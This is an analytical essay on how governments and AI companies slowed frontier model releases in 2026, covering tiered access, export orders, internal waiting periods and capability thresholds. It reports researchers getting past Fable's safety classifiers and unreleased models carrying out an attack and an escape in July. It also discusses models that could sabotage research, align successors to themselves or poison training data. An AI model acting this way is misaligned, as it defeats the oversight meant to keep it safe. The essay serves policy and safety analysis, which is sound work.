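On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. The general public could use Fable. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block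 many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them should still reach nothing dangerous.

With access tiers like these, a developer can sell a model to the public immediately and restrict who may use its riskiest abilities, indefinitely if it chooses. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model. It first slowed the release because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

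Tiered release depends on the filter that separates the tiers. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which fell short of the standard that more capable models require. The passage appears in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause has a trigger and an exit condition, but the passage does not specify how long it will last or how good the classifiers must be, and Anthropic itself judges whether they are good enough. Because the pause applies to "general" release, the company could still offer the models to selected partners.

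Johnson treats this pause and the six-week delay to pretraining as the same event, but Amodei described them separately and also described a temporary limit on Anthropic's own use of one model.

### Washington's thirty days

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also requires officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together.

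The review period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the company first releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before public sale. The text does not prevent officials from testing a model while the company is still finishing its own tests, in which case the review need not delay the release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Critics of that draft worried that voluntary review could become a licensing system.

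The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. The legal publication Just Security pointed out that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully, and that the order invoked no such statute.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, wherever they were. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone three days after their release.

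The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise and found that older and weaker models could do the same. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying this standard across the industry would halt practically every new release. It still supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress defined a fair and transparent process.

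Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal.

While Anthropic's models were still off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies received access on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government,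 but Axios reported that officials had to approve each customer.

Government testers then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Altman had said the company planned an open launch on June 26, so the government's request delayed the release by 13 days. Few delays in AI are this easy to measure, because developers rarely say publicly when they would otherwise have acted.

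### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps created a licensing system in practice. The administration had still not published its framework when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for Lawfare in October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

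The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument at greater length. Conner concedes that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one". Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. A company could in theory refuse to take part, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner adds that a secret process invites favouritism. For example, before an election, the White House could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A neutral release board of the kind proposed in 2021 would be one way to address this favouritism.

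Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

These events resembled licensing more in effect than in form. In the summer of 2026, a company could hardly sell a frontier model in the United States against the wishes of the White House. But a licensing agency normally has published criteria, a decision deadline and an appeals process, and outsiders could see none of these here. Companies therefore could not predict how long a delay would last or what would end it. Both June delays were short, which is some evidence that officials wanted to fix particular problems rather than slow AI down, but the same arrangement would have allowed much longer delays.

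### What the extra time is good for

A delay gives people time to test the model, but testing will not reveal every fault. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, yet within three days of the release the government had heard of a new way around them. Some faults appear only when many people use a model for many purposes, which is a reason to widen access in steps instead of releasing the model to everybody at once after a delay. Thirteen days is also short for anything beyond technical tests. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research into a system's effects on society takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

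The time can also be used for defence, because a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners repair them before attackers get a similar tool. Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share newly found flaws and distribute repairs. It also requires officials to give organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to defensive tools.

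Delaying a model's release helps defenders only if they can use the model, or at least receive its findings, during the delay. OpenAI complained that government-approved access keeps the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others, and said that it should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is sound. A preview for 20 companies leaves out nearly every hospital and bank. Those left out benefit only if a participant finds the flaws in their software and tells them.

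### What goes on inside the company meanwhile

A release delay does not stop the developer from using the model to build its successor. In August, Anthropic disclosed a model it called "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Its staff nonetheless used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks.

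Delaying a model's release can indirectly slow AI development or speed it up. A company that withholds a model loses sales, which leaves it less money for its next training run. But it can also give its researchers the chips it would have used to serve customers. Rival developers and outside safety researchers cannot use the withheld model, so a long delay could slow everyone except the company that built it, and widen that company's lead.

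The Commerce Department's directive was a partial exception. It covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, so it formally restricted internal use as well, though by nationality rather than by the kind of work.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reports that by November, some employees were asking whether the strongest models should ever go on sale. Many no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Some saw a compromise in which the companies would keep the models internal and offer outsiders products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics.

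OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

Anthropic's reply is right about the danger that criminals will use a model to attack computers, since withholding the model helps a great deal as long as nobody steals the weights. But the reply is incomplete about the danger that the model itself will act against its developer's wishes. Withholding does little to prevent this, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. An internal-only policy might even increase this danger if the company came to rely on models that few outsiders had examined.

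Proposals for legislation have the same problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to block or reverse a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The power would cover four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A ban on release addresses the first two fairly directly, but it would not stop automated research, which takes place mostly inside the developer's own offices.

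### What counts as a release

Suppose a developer withholds a model from the public but sells it to fifty firms. Under Trump's order, the period of government access ends before the first trusted partner receives the model, so the sale counts as a release. Under Anthropic's pause on "general" release, it probably does not. The number of firms is also a poor measure of how many people have access. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will provide Claude to 50,000 employees, and fifty customers of that size would have 2.5 million users. If one of the firms builds the model into an app, the number of users has no limit. A better rule would count users, or list the purposes for which partners may use the model and forbid resale.

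Publishing a model's weights is a much more serious step than selling access to it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because customers reached it through servers that Anthropic or its partners could switch off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) emphasises that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. Anyone can copy them and run the model without the classifiers that surrounded it. Testers therefore have to finish before publication, and they have to test the model without those classifiers. A leak can also end a delay early. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

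A developer can pass on some of a withheld model's ability by training a smaller model on its answers, a method called distillation. A rule that delays only the large model lets the company sell the small one immediately, while a rule that covers everything derived from the large model may hold back products that add no danger. The government's limit on GPT-5.6 applied to all three versions, including the middle one, Terra, which OpenAI described as comparable to the already available GPT-5.5 at half the price. For 13 days, the limit thus withheld a model roughly as able as one the public already had. Testing each model's own abilities would avoid both problems, though it would take longer.

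Updates are hard to regulate because the same rule has to cover both repairs and new abilities. The version of Fable that returned on July 1 had a new classifier, so it behaved differently from the one Anthropic had withdrawn. If every change had to wait 30 days, users would have gone another month without the repaired model, or the faulty one would have stayed available to attackers for that month. If updates were exempt, a developer could avoid the delay by calling its next model an update. A rule that covered only changes to the weights would also be inadequate, because a developer can make the same model more dangerous by loosening its filters. A workable rule might let companies tighten safeguards immediately and treat any increase in what users can do as a new release, but someone would have to measure that increase each time.

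### Thirty more days

The hypothetical developer finishes a model every 120 days and normally releases it 60 days later. Suppose a government makes it wait another 30 days.

| | Normal schedule | With 30 more days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public gets the first model | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Developer finishes the second model | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Public gets the second model | Day 180 | Day 210 |
| Days in each 120-day cycle when the developer's best model is ahead of the public's | 60 | 90 |

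Delaying the release does not delay the successor, and the developer still completes 570 days' worth of research in 360 days. But people outside the company now spend three-quarters of the time, instead of half, with a weaker model than the one its engineers use.

Depending on its wording, the rule may not have even this effect. If it forbids release during the 30 days after a model is finished, it changes nothing, because this developer already waits 60. It also changes nothing if government testers do their work during those 60 days, as the executive order would allow.

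If a developer releases every model 30 days late, each one still spends 120 days as its newest on sale, so the developer loses a month's head start once rather than a month of sales on every model. It can lose more if a rival without a delay sells something better during the extra 30 days.

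## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

A waiting period bars a developer from using a newly finished model for capabilities research until a set time has passed. A release delay does roughly the reverse, restricting public access but not internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against imposing a release delay unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

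### How the wait works

The waiting period starts when training ends. Until it is over, engineers keep the new model out of the tools that write training code, produce data and run experiments, and use its predecessor instead. Testers examine the new model in the meantime, and under most versions of the rule customers may already be using it. When the period ends, engineers can start using the new model in their research. Any stronger model it helps to build then has its own waiting period.

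Research continues during the wait, so each day of waiting reduces progress only by the difference between what the new model would have contributed and what the old one does. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections finishes a model every 120 days, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. Suppose a rule takes effect on day 0, when the first model is already in use. With a 60-day wait, engineers work with the first model until day 180 instead of day 120, and with the second until day 300 instead of day 240.

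| Wait for each new model | Work done in 360 days, in days at the day-0 speed | Days behind schedule on day 360 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 570 | 0 |
| 14 days | 552.5 | 8 |
| 60 days | 495 | 33 |
| 90 days | 457.5 | 50 |
| 270 days | 360 | 93 |

The table treats the later models as equally capable with or without the waiting periods. In practice, the lost research would make them somewhat weaker, so the true delay would be longer.

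If each model made research only 1.1 times as fast as the last, a 60-day wait would put the developer about 10 days behind after a year instead of 33. Lifland and colleagues count this as an advantage. The rule has its largest effect if AI speeds up AI research dramatically, the case they consider most dangerous, and people who doubt such a speedup will happen have little reason to oppose the rule.

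### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's experiment

Amodei proposed a waiting period in his November essay as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. During this period, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would not be allowed to help improve future frontier models. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

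Amodei's reason is that recursive self-improvement is a broad spectrum, though people treat it as something a company either does or doesn't do. At one end are jobs that AI companies have given to models for years, such as making the arithmetic on their chips more efficient or writing code to filter data. At the other end is "full RSI", his term for models building their successors without human help, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He wants the law to draw a principled line somewhere in between.

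A waiting period does not quite draw that line, because it restricts which model does the work but not how much of the work a model may do. A company that handed its entire research programme to a 91-day-old model would comply with a 90-day rule. The rule guarantees a gap in each generation during which people can examine the new model before it has any influence on the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes another phrase of Amodei's that fits the mechanism better: "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

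Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Whenever it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait two weeks before using that model in research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones, according to the commitment as reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

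Anthropic's commitment and the proposed law differ in scope as well as length. The law would apply only to a significant increase in capability, while the commitment covers any advance of the frontier. Whether the commitment applies also depends on the aim of the research, whereas the law's application would depend on what the model is used for. These differences determine the outcome of several of the hard cases below.

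### Lags and freezes

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes two ways to restrict which models a company may use for AI research. Under a lag, the company may use only models that are at least a set number of months old, or that are no more capable than the models it had trained that many months ago. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a chosen level of capability.

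Amodei's waiting period and the nine-month rule from Lifland and colleagues are both lags. A lag lets the permitted tools keep improving, though they stay behind the best model, whereas a freeze stops them from improving. If a government froze the hypothetical developer's tools at the level of its first model, AI would never again increase the speed of its research, and the company would fall further behind its old schedule every day. It would still make progress through better chips and human ideas.

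Lifland and colleagues think one country acting alone could maintain a freeze only if the level were fairly high. They don't explain why, but foreign rivals would be free to use stronger models, and each new one would add to the pressure to lift a low freeze. The strictest freeze they mention would ban the use of AI in AI research altogether.

Unlike a simple lag, which needs only dates, a freeze needs an agreed measure of capability. Amodei's version needs both, because someone has to decide which models are significantly more capable before the dates can be applied.

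### Restricting models instead of compute

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued for pacing AI by blocking internal deployment rather than by moving compute out of research. According to elifland and romeo, Hubinger mostly has in mind a system in which what a company may do depends on risk assessments. Under such a system, a company that could not show that a model was safe to use internally would have to keep it out of use, however many days had passed.

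The July attack showed that a misaligned model can do damage before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that staff could also misuse an unreleased model and thieves could steal its weights. Lifland and colleagues add that a model used for AI research could, if capable enough, sabotage the work and align its successor to itself instead of to people. A lag delays the model's opportunity to do this. A cap on research compute leaves the newest model in the laboratory but gives it fewer chips.

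The AI Futures Project likes the idea but does not share Hubinger's preference. elifland and romeo rate compute caps as equal to lags and freezes or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has little effect until models contribute more to research. Compared with requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, a lag therefore allows faster progress early and slower progress later. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze. Given the political obstacles, they would push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

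A fixed wait also has a weakness that Hubinger's version avoids. If testers find on day 50 that a model has tried to influence the training of its successor, the company may still put it to work ten days later under a 60-day rule. Lifland and colleagues point out that the sensible response is to withdraw the model until there is a remedy. A fixed wait cannot require that, although Amodei's agency could if it had the power to extend one model's wait. Relying on risk assessments, however, requires somebody to judge them well and resist pressure from the company.

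The rules also differ in how much internal use they forbid. Amodei's bars a new model from only one kind of work, so agents running on it could still maintain the company's computer systems on the first day. His rule would do nothing to prevent an escape like the one in July. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that forbids every internal use except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because short tests often miss faults that appear only in swarms of agents, in long tasks or in models with lasting memory.

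### Whether customers wait too

An internal-only rule restricts the developer's own researchers but lets the company sell the model immediately. A "uniform" rule, as elifland and romeo call it, delays customers as well. The uniform rule is harder to evade, since nobody can get the model's help through an ordinary customer account or hire an outside firm to do the research with it. It is also much more expensive, because the company earns nothing from its best model during the wait.

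Under an internal-only rule, the public can get a model before its developer's researchers do, the reverse of the usual order, if the wait is longer than the time before public release. The hypothetical developer releases each model after 60 days, so with a 90-day wait customers would have it 30 days before the researchers. With a 14-day wait, the researchers would still have it 46 days before customers.

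In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports Amodei's waiting period but would amend it so that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Otherwise, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, because preparing a release takes filters, legal work and training in skills such as designing slides, none of which a company needs to automate its own research. Public use would also show governments and outside researchers what the models can do.

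In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a milder rule, under which companies could use any publicly released model for research with no further wait. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model averaged about five points ahead of its best public one on the capability index in METR's report on the company. The rule would have removed that lead, though Brinton concedes that it would not be enough on its own to pace AI.

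The obvious objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards with the public should trust them even less in the data centre where the model builds its successor, since a misaligned model there could poison the next one's training data. This reply is convincing about monitoring but less so about misuse, because a model that would help a stranger make a biological weapon may be reasonably safe with a few hundred vetted engineers. To address this, Patel would let the company release a version with more safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable, and that version could even refuse to do advanced AI research.

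The amendment would have made a difference in November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Under Patel's rule, those models could not have worked on their successors either. But the rule would put more pressure on a company in that position to declare its filters adequate, since each day of delay would hold back its research as well as its sales.

### The day training ends

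A waiting period that starts "after training" requires a date when training ended, and there may not be one. Developers keep training models after pretraining, and an internal model, which has no launch date or version number to keep stable, can change every week. If a company counted from the end of pretraining, a 14-day wait could run out while it was still training the model to follow instructions, so the wait would not delay the company at all. If it counted from the last change to the weights, a model that was continually trained would never be allowed to help with research.

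The proposal from annawang avoids the problem by applying the waiting period to each saved copy of a model instead of to the model as a whole. Developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals during training. For each checkpoint it wants to use, the company would file a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string calculated from the exact weights, so any change to the weights produces a different hash. The company could use the checkpoint a set number of days after the filing. Training could continue indefinitely, but the copy that engineers work with would always be at least that many days old. Filing a half-trained copy early would not shorten the wait for later copies, because each copy has its own waiting period.

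Repairing a model restarts its waiting period. If the company corrects a fault on day 55, the corrected weights have a new hash and start again at day 0, while the faulty copy becomes available five days later. For emergencies, annawang would let the auditor clear one named checkpoint early, solely to respond to a specific incident, and another body would then confirm or revoke the decision. Alternatively, the waiting period could start from any earlier checkpoint similar enough to the one the company ends up using. Small repairs would then not require a second wait, but someone would have to judge the similarity.

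This scheme does not count further training of a checkpoint as using it. annawang considered pausing training during the wait too, but decided against it because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and better algorithms would accumulate unused. However, the exemption is broad enough to let a model do a researcher's job in its own training. In one common kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, and the rule would permit the same model to invent the tasks and grade the answers.

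### How large a step starts a new clock

Requiring a full wait for every slightly better checkpoint would create constant paperwork, but if the rule covered only large improvements, a developer could avoid it by dividing a large improvement into small ones. For example, if a rule covers any model that is at least 10 points better than its predecessor on some scale, a developer whose models are each 4 points better than the last would never have to wait, however large the total improvement.

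To fix this, annawang's design compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The third model in the series is then 12 points above the reference and has to wait. The first two do not have to wait, so the company can always use a model up to 10 points ahead of the last one that testers examined for the full period. The waiting rule covers a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the reference. Models below an absolute minimum of capability are exempt, and a developer that wrongly claims any exemption faces a penalty.

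Anthropic's wording has a different problem. A model that "advances the frontier" could be one that is better than anything Anthropic has built or one that is better than anything anyone has built. On the second reading, a company slightly behind its rivals could improve its models quickly and never have to wait. Neither reading covers improvements outside the model's weights. For example, new software that lets a thousand copies of an old model divide up a project may speed up research more than a new model would.

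### Safety research with the new model

The waiting period is partly meant for studying the new model, and safety researchers benefit most when they can start immediately. Every version of the rule therefore needs to allow testing. Whether the model may do safety research itself is harder to decide. For example, it might design a method that makes future models follow instructions more reliably, which would make them both safer and more useful.

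Anthropic's commitment depends on what the research is "aimed at", so it would seem to allow this project if the researchers' purpose was safety. Larsen and Dean define capabilities research by its effect, and a waiting period that used their definition would forbid the project. A test of purpose is easy to abuse, because a company can describe most work on reliability as safety work. A test of effect is harder to abuse, but it would keep the best available model out of much of the research that the delay is supposed to make time for. One argument for keeping the model out anyway is that a model that nobody has finished testing is a poor choice to design the safeguards for its successor.

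Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. To get around this, they suggest limiting safety research to a set share of a company's compute and requiring the company to publish the results. The company could still pass off capabilities research as safety research, but its competitors would benefit from the published results. Every version requires an auditor to judge whether what a model is doing counts as AI research, which Lifland and colleagues think is feasible after some trial and error.

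### Smaller models trained on the new one

Suppose that during the wait the developer distils the new model's programming ability into a small model. The small model is weaker than the new model but better at programming than the older models that engineers are allowed to use. The engineers would like to start using it the next day.

Amodei's proposed law would stop the new model from improving "future frontier AI models". A small model may not be a frontier model, so the law might permit both its training and its immediate use. Anthropic's own promise leaves out the word "frontier" and appears to forbid both. The definition of a lag by elifland and romeo suggests that the engineers may use the small model if it is no more capable than the models that have already waited. But an average over many tests could hide that the small model is much better at the programming that AI research requires.

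The simplest solution is to apply the rest of the new model's waiting period to any model trained on its output. Under a release delay, this rule would keep harmless products off the market. Here it would be much less disruptive, because customers could still buy the small model while the developer's researchers waited to use it.

The same problem arises with data. The company can train on customers' conversations with the new model, and an outside firm could use the model to make training data and sell it back. Larsen and Dean put such computing in a separate category, which accounts for 2% of the total in their example. For a rule on compute shares, Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and a waiting period could include both conditions. It would also have to forbid making the data, because a developer could otherwise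 store data during a 60-day wait and train on it as soon as the wait ended.

### Whether fourteen days is worth having

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's commitment nearly worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will come before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would then add up to a delay of 84 days, and only if no progress happened during them. Gould and Bostock, who allow for research continuing with the older model, estimate a delay of about 37 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends a much longer wait for the whole industry but will not adopt it without assurance that competitors will do the same. In Häggström's view, a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that.

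Lifland also wants a much longer wait but views the 14 days more favourably. He considers the delay "non-negligible" if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress, and says it gives the company practice. Amodei likewise presents the commitment as a small first step.

The experiment could be quite valuable as practice, because even a short wait forces Anthropic to decide when a model is finished, which models count and what safety researchers may do with them. If Anthropic publishes those decisions and any exceptions it made, legislators could copy what worked or learn from the mistakes. The experiment will be weaker evidence of whether engineers would obey a longer wait. They have little reason to cheat when the better model is two weeks away, but would have much more if it were three months away and a rival were already using its own.

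## Capability thresholds that may be crossed only with safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a developer may not train or use a model unless stated safeguards are in place. People in the field call this rule an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, training or use stops until the developer shows safeguard Y. Unlike a waiting period, which holds back every new model for the same number of days, a threshold holds back only models that can do X, and only while Y is missing, so there is no delay if the developer prepared Y in advance.

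Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes three things a society needs in order to build advanced AI safely: ways to make new capabilities safe, ways to judge how risky they are, and the ability to hold back when necessary. A threshold rule makes holding back depend on the other two. If testers misjudge either a capability's risks or its safeguards, development stops at the wrong time or not at all.

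### Thresholds in company policies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an association of AI companies, lists frameworks of this kind from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company specifies in advance some abilities that would be intolerably dangerous without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical skills to make and use biological weapons, and then tests its models for them. Some frameworks also list the safeguards that each ability requires. Others require a second assessment, of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A list is easier to check, but a second assessment can take account of safeguards that didn't exist when the company wrote its framework.

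Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for automated AI research, in quite different places.

| Policy | Threshold | What the company must then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, before its 2026 revision | The model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Protect the weights better and make a written case that it has the risks from misaligned models under control |
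| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | The model can fully automate AI research. The evidence could be a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Protect the weights better and make a safety case before public release or large-scale internal use |

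A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A model could probably replace one junior researcher well before it could replace any team at Google, so the same model might cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's threshold is the only one of the three that calls for a halt to development. But if OpenAI relied on the speed of progress as its evidence, it would discover that it had crossed the threshold only several months later.

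### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now plans to delay development for safety only if it believes both that it has a significant lead over its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new policy relies more on publication, and Anthropic regularly releases a long report on the risks of its models.

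The rule had depended only on a model and its safeguards, and the revision made it depend on competitors too. Two evenly matched companies could each conclude that neither has a significant lead, and both would continue. Anthropic can still choose to stop, as it did when it delayed its next pretraining run in November, but a voluntary stop doesn't create a commitment that outsiders can hold a company to next time.

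Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Some revision is sensible, because a threshold written two years earlier may describe the danger badly. But when a company changes a threshold that its own models are approaching, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the threshold or weakening it. They may not even agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

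### The proposals of November 30

Amodei and the heads of OpenAI published new threshold proposals on the same day. The last of Amodei's five principles for legislation would bar developers from training or deploying a model that passes set levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by Lifland. Companies would carry out a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could then block a public release, a training run or internal use. This power is much broader than the one over releases in Amodei's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* because it covers the stages where automated AI research takes place.

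Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. "Corresponding" will be the hardest word for the law's drafters to define, because nobody has a scale for comparing gains in capability with gains in safeguards. A developer whose model becomes twice as good at hacking can't show that its safeguards have become twice as good.

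Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure.

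Their post doesn't specify a level for the first limit, a timetable, or who would check compliance and punish breaches. It does say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Losing that safeguard would therefore trigger the stop, whereas in the usual form of the rule, reaching a capability triggers the stop and adding a safeguard ends it. One advantage is that a company can test its monitoring directly by planting bad behavior and counting how much the monitors catch. The rule also needs a pass mark, which may have to rise with the number of agents, since monitors that catch 95% of planted sabotage may be adequate for a hundred agents but far from adequate for a million.

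The reference to human abilities is ambiguous. If "people" means people working without AI, the limit will hardly move for decades. If it means people with the best AI tools, each new model raises both human ability and the limit, so the rule might never restrict any model.

### Measuring an ability before it matters

A threshold works only if testers find the dangerous ability before it can do harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of test. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. This takes relatively little time and labor, but it can seldom show that a model is safe if the model outperforms all earlier ones. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that attackers usually lack, such as laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model supplies it. In a threat simulation, novices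 attempt the main steps of an attack with and without the model's help, and testers measure the difference. The last two methods provide better evidence about danger but take much more time and expert labor.

Such tests have become too easy for the best models. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some in AI research. METR wanted to set a quick upper bound on the model's abilities but could not. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the trend in earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and the weaknesses testers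 saw. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Hard tests are scarce partly because they are expensive. To find out how difficult a task is, testers usually pay skilled people to do it. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. A new model may make the tasks useless before the results are in. Estimates also become less certain near the top of a test. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February, the best estimate of the length of software task it could complete half the time was 12 hours, with an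 upper bound of 60.

After Anthropic ran out of tests for that model, it asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level colleague, and they said no. METR's (2026) review of the resulting February report found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are known to answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and the question was too narrow because AI could speed up research substantially before it replaced anyone.

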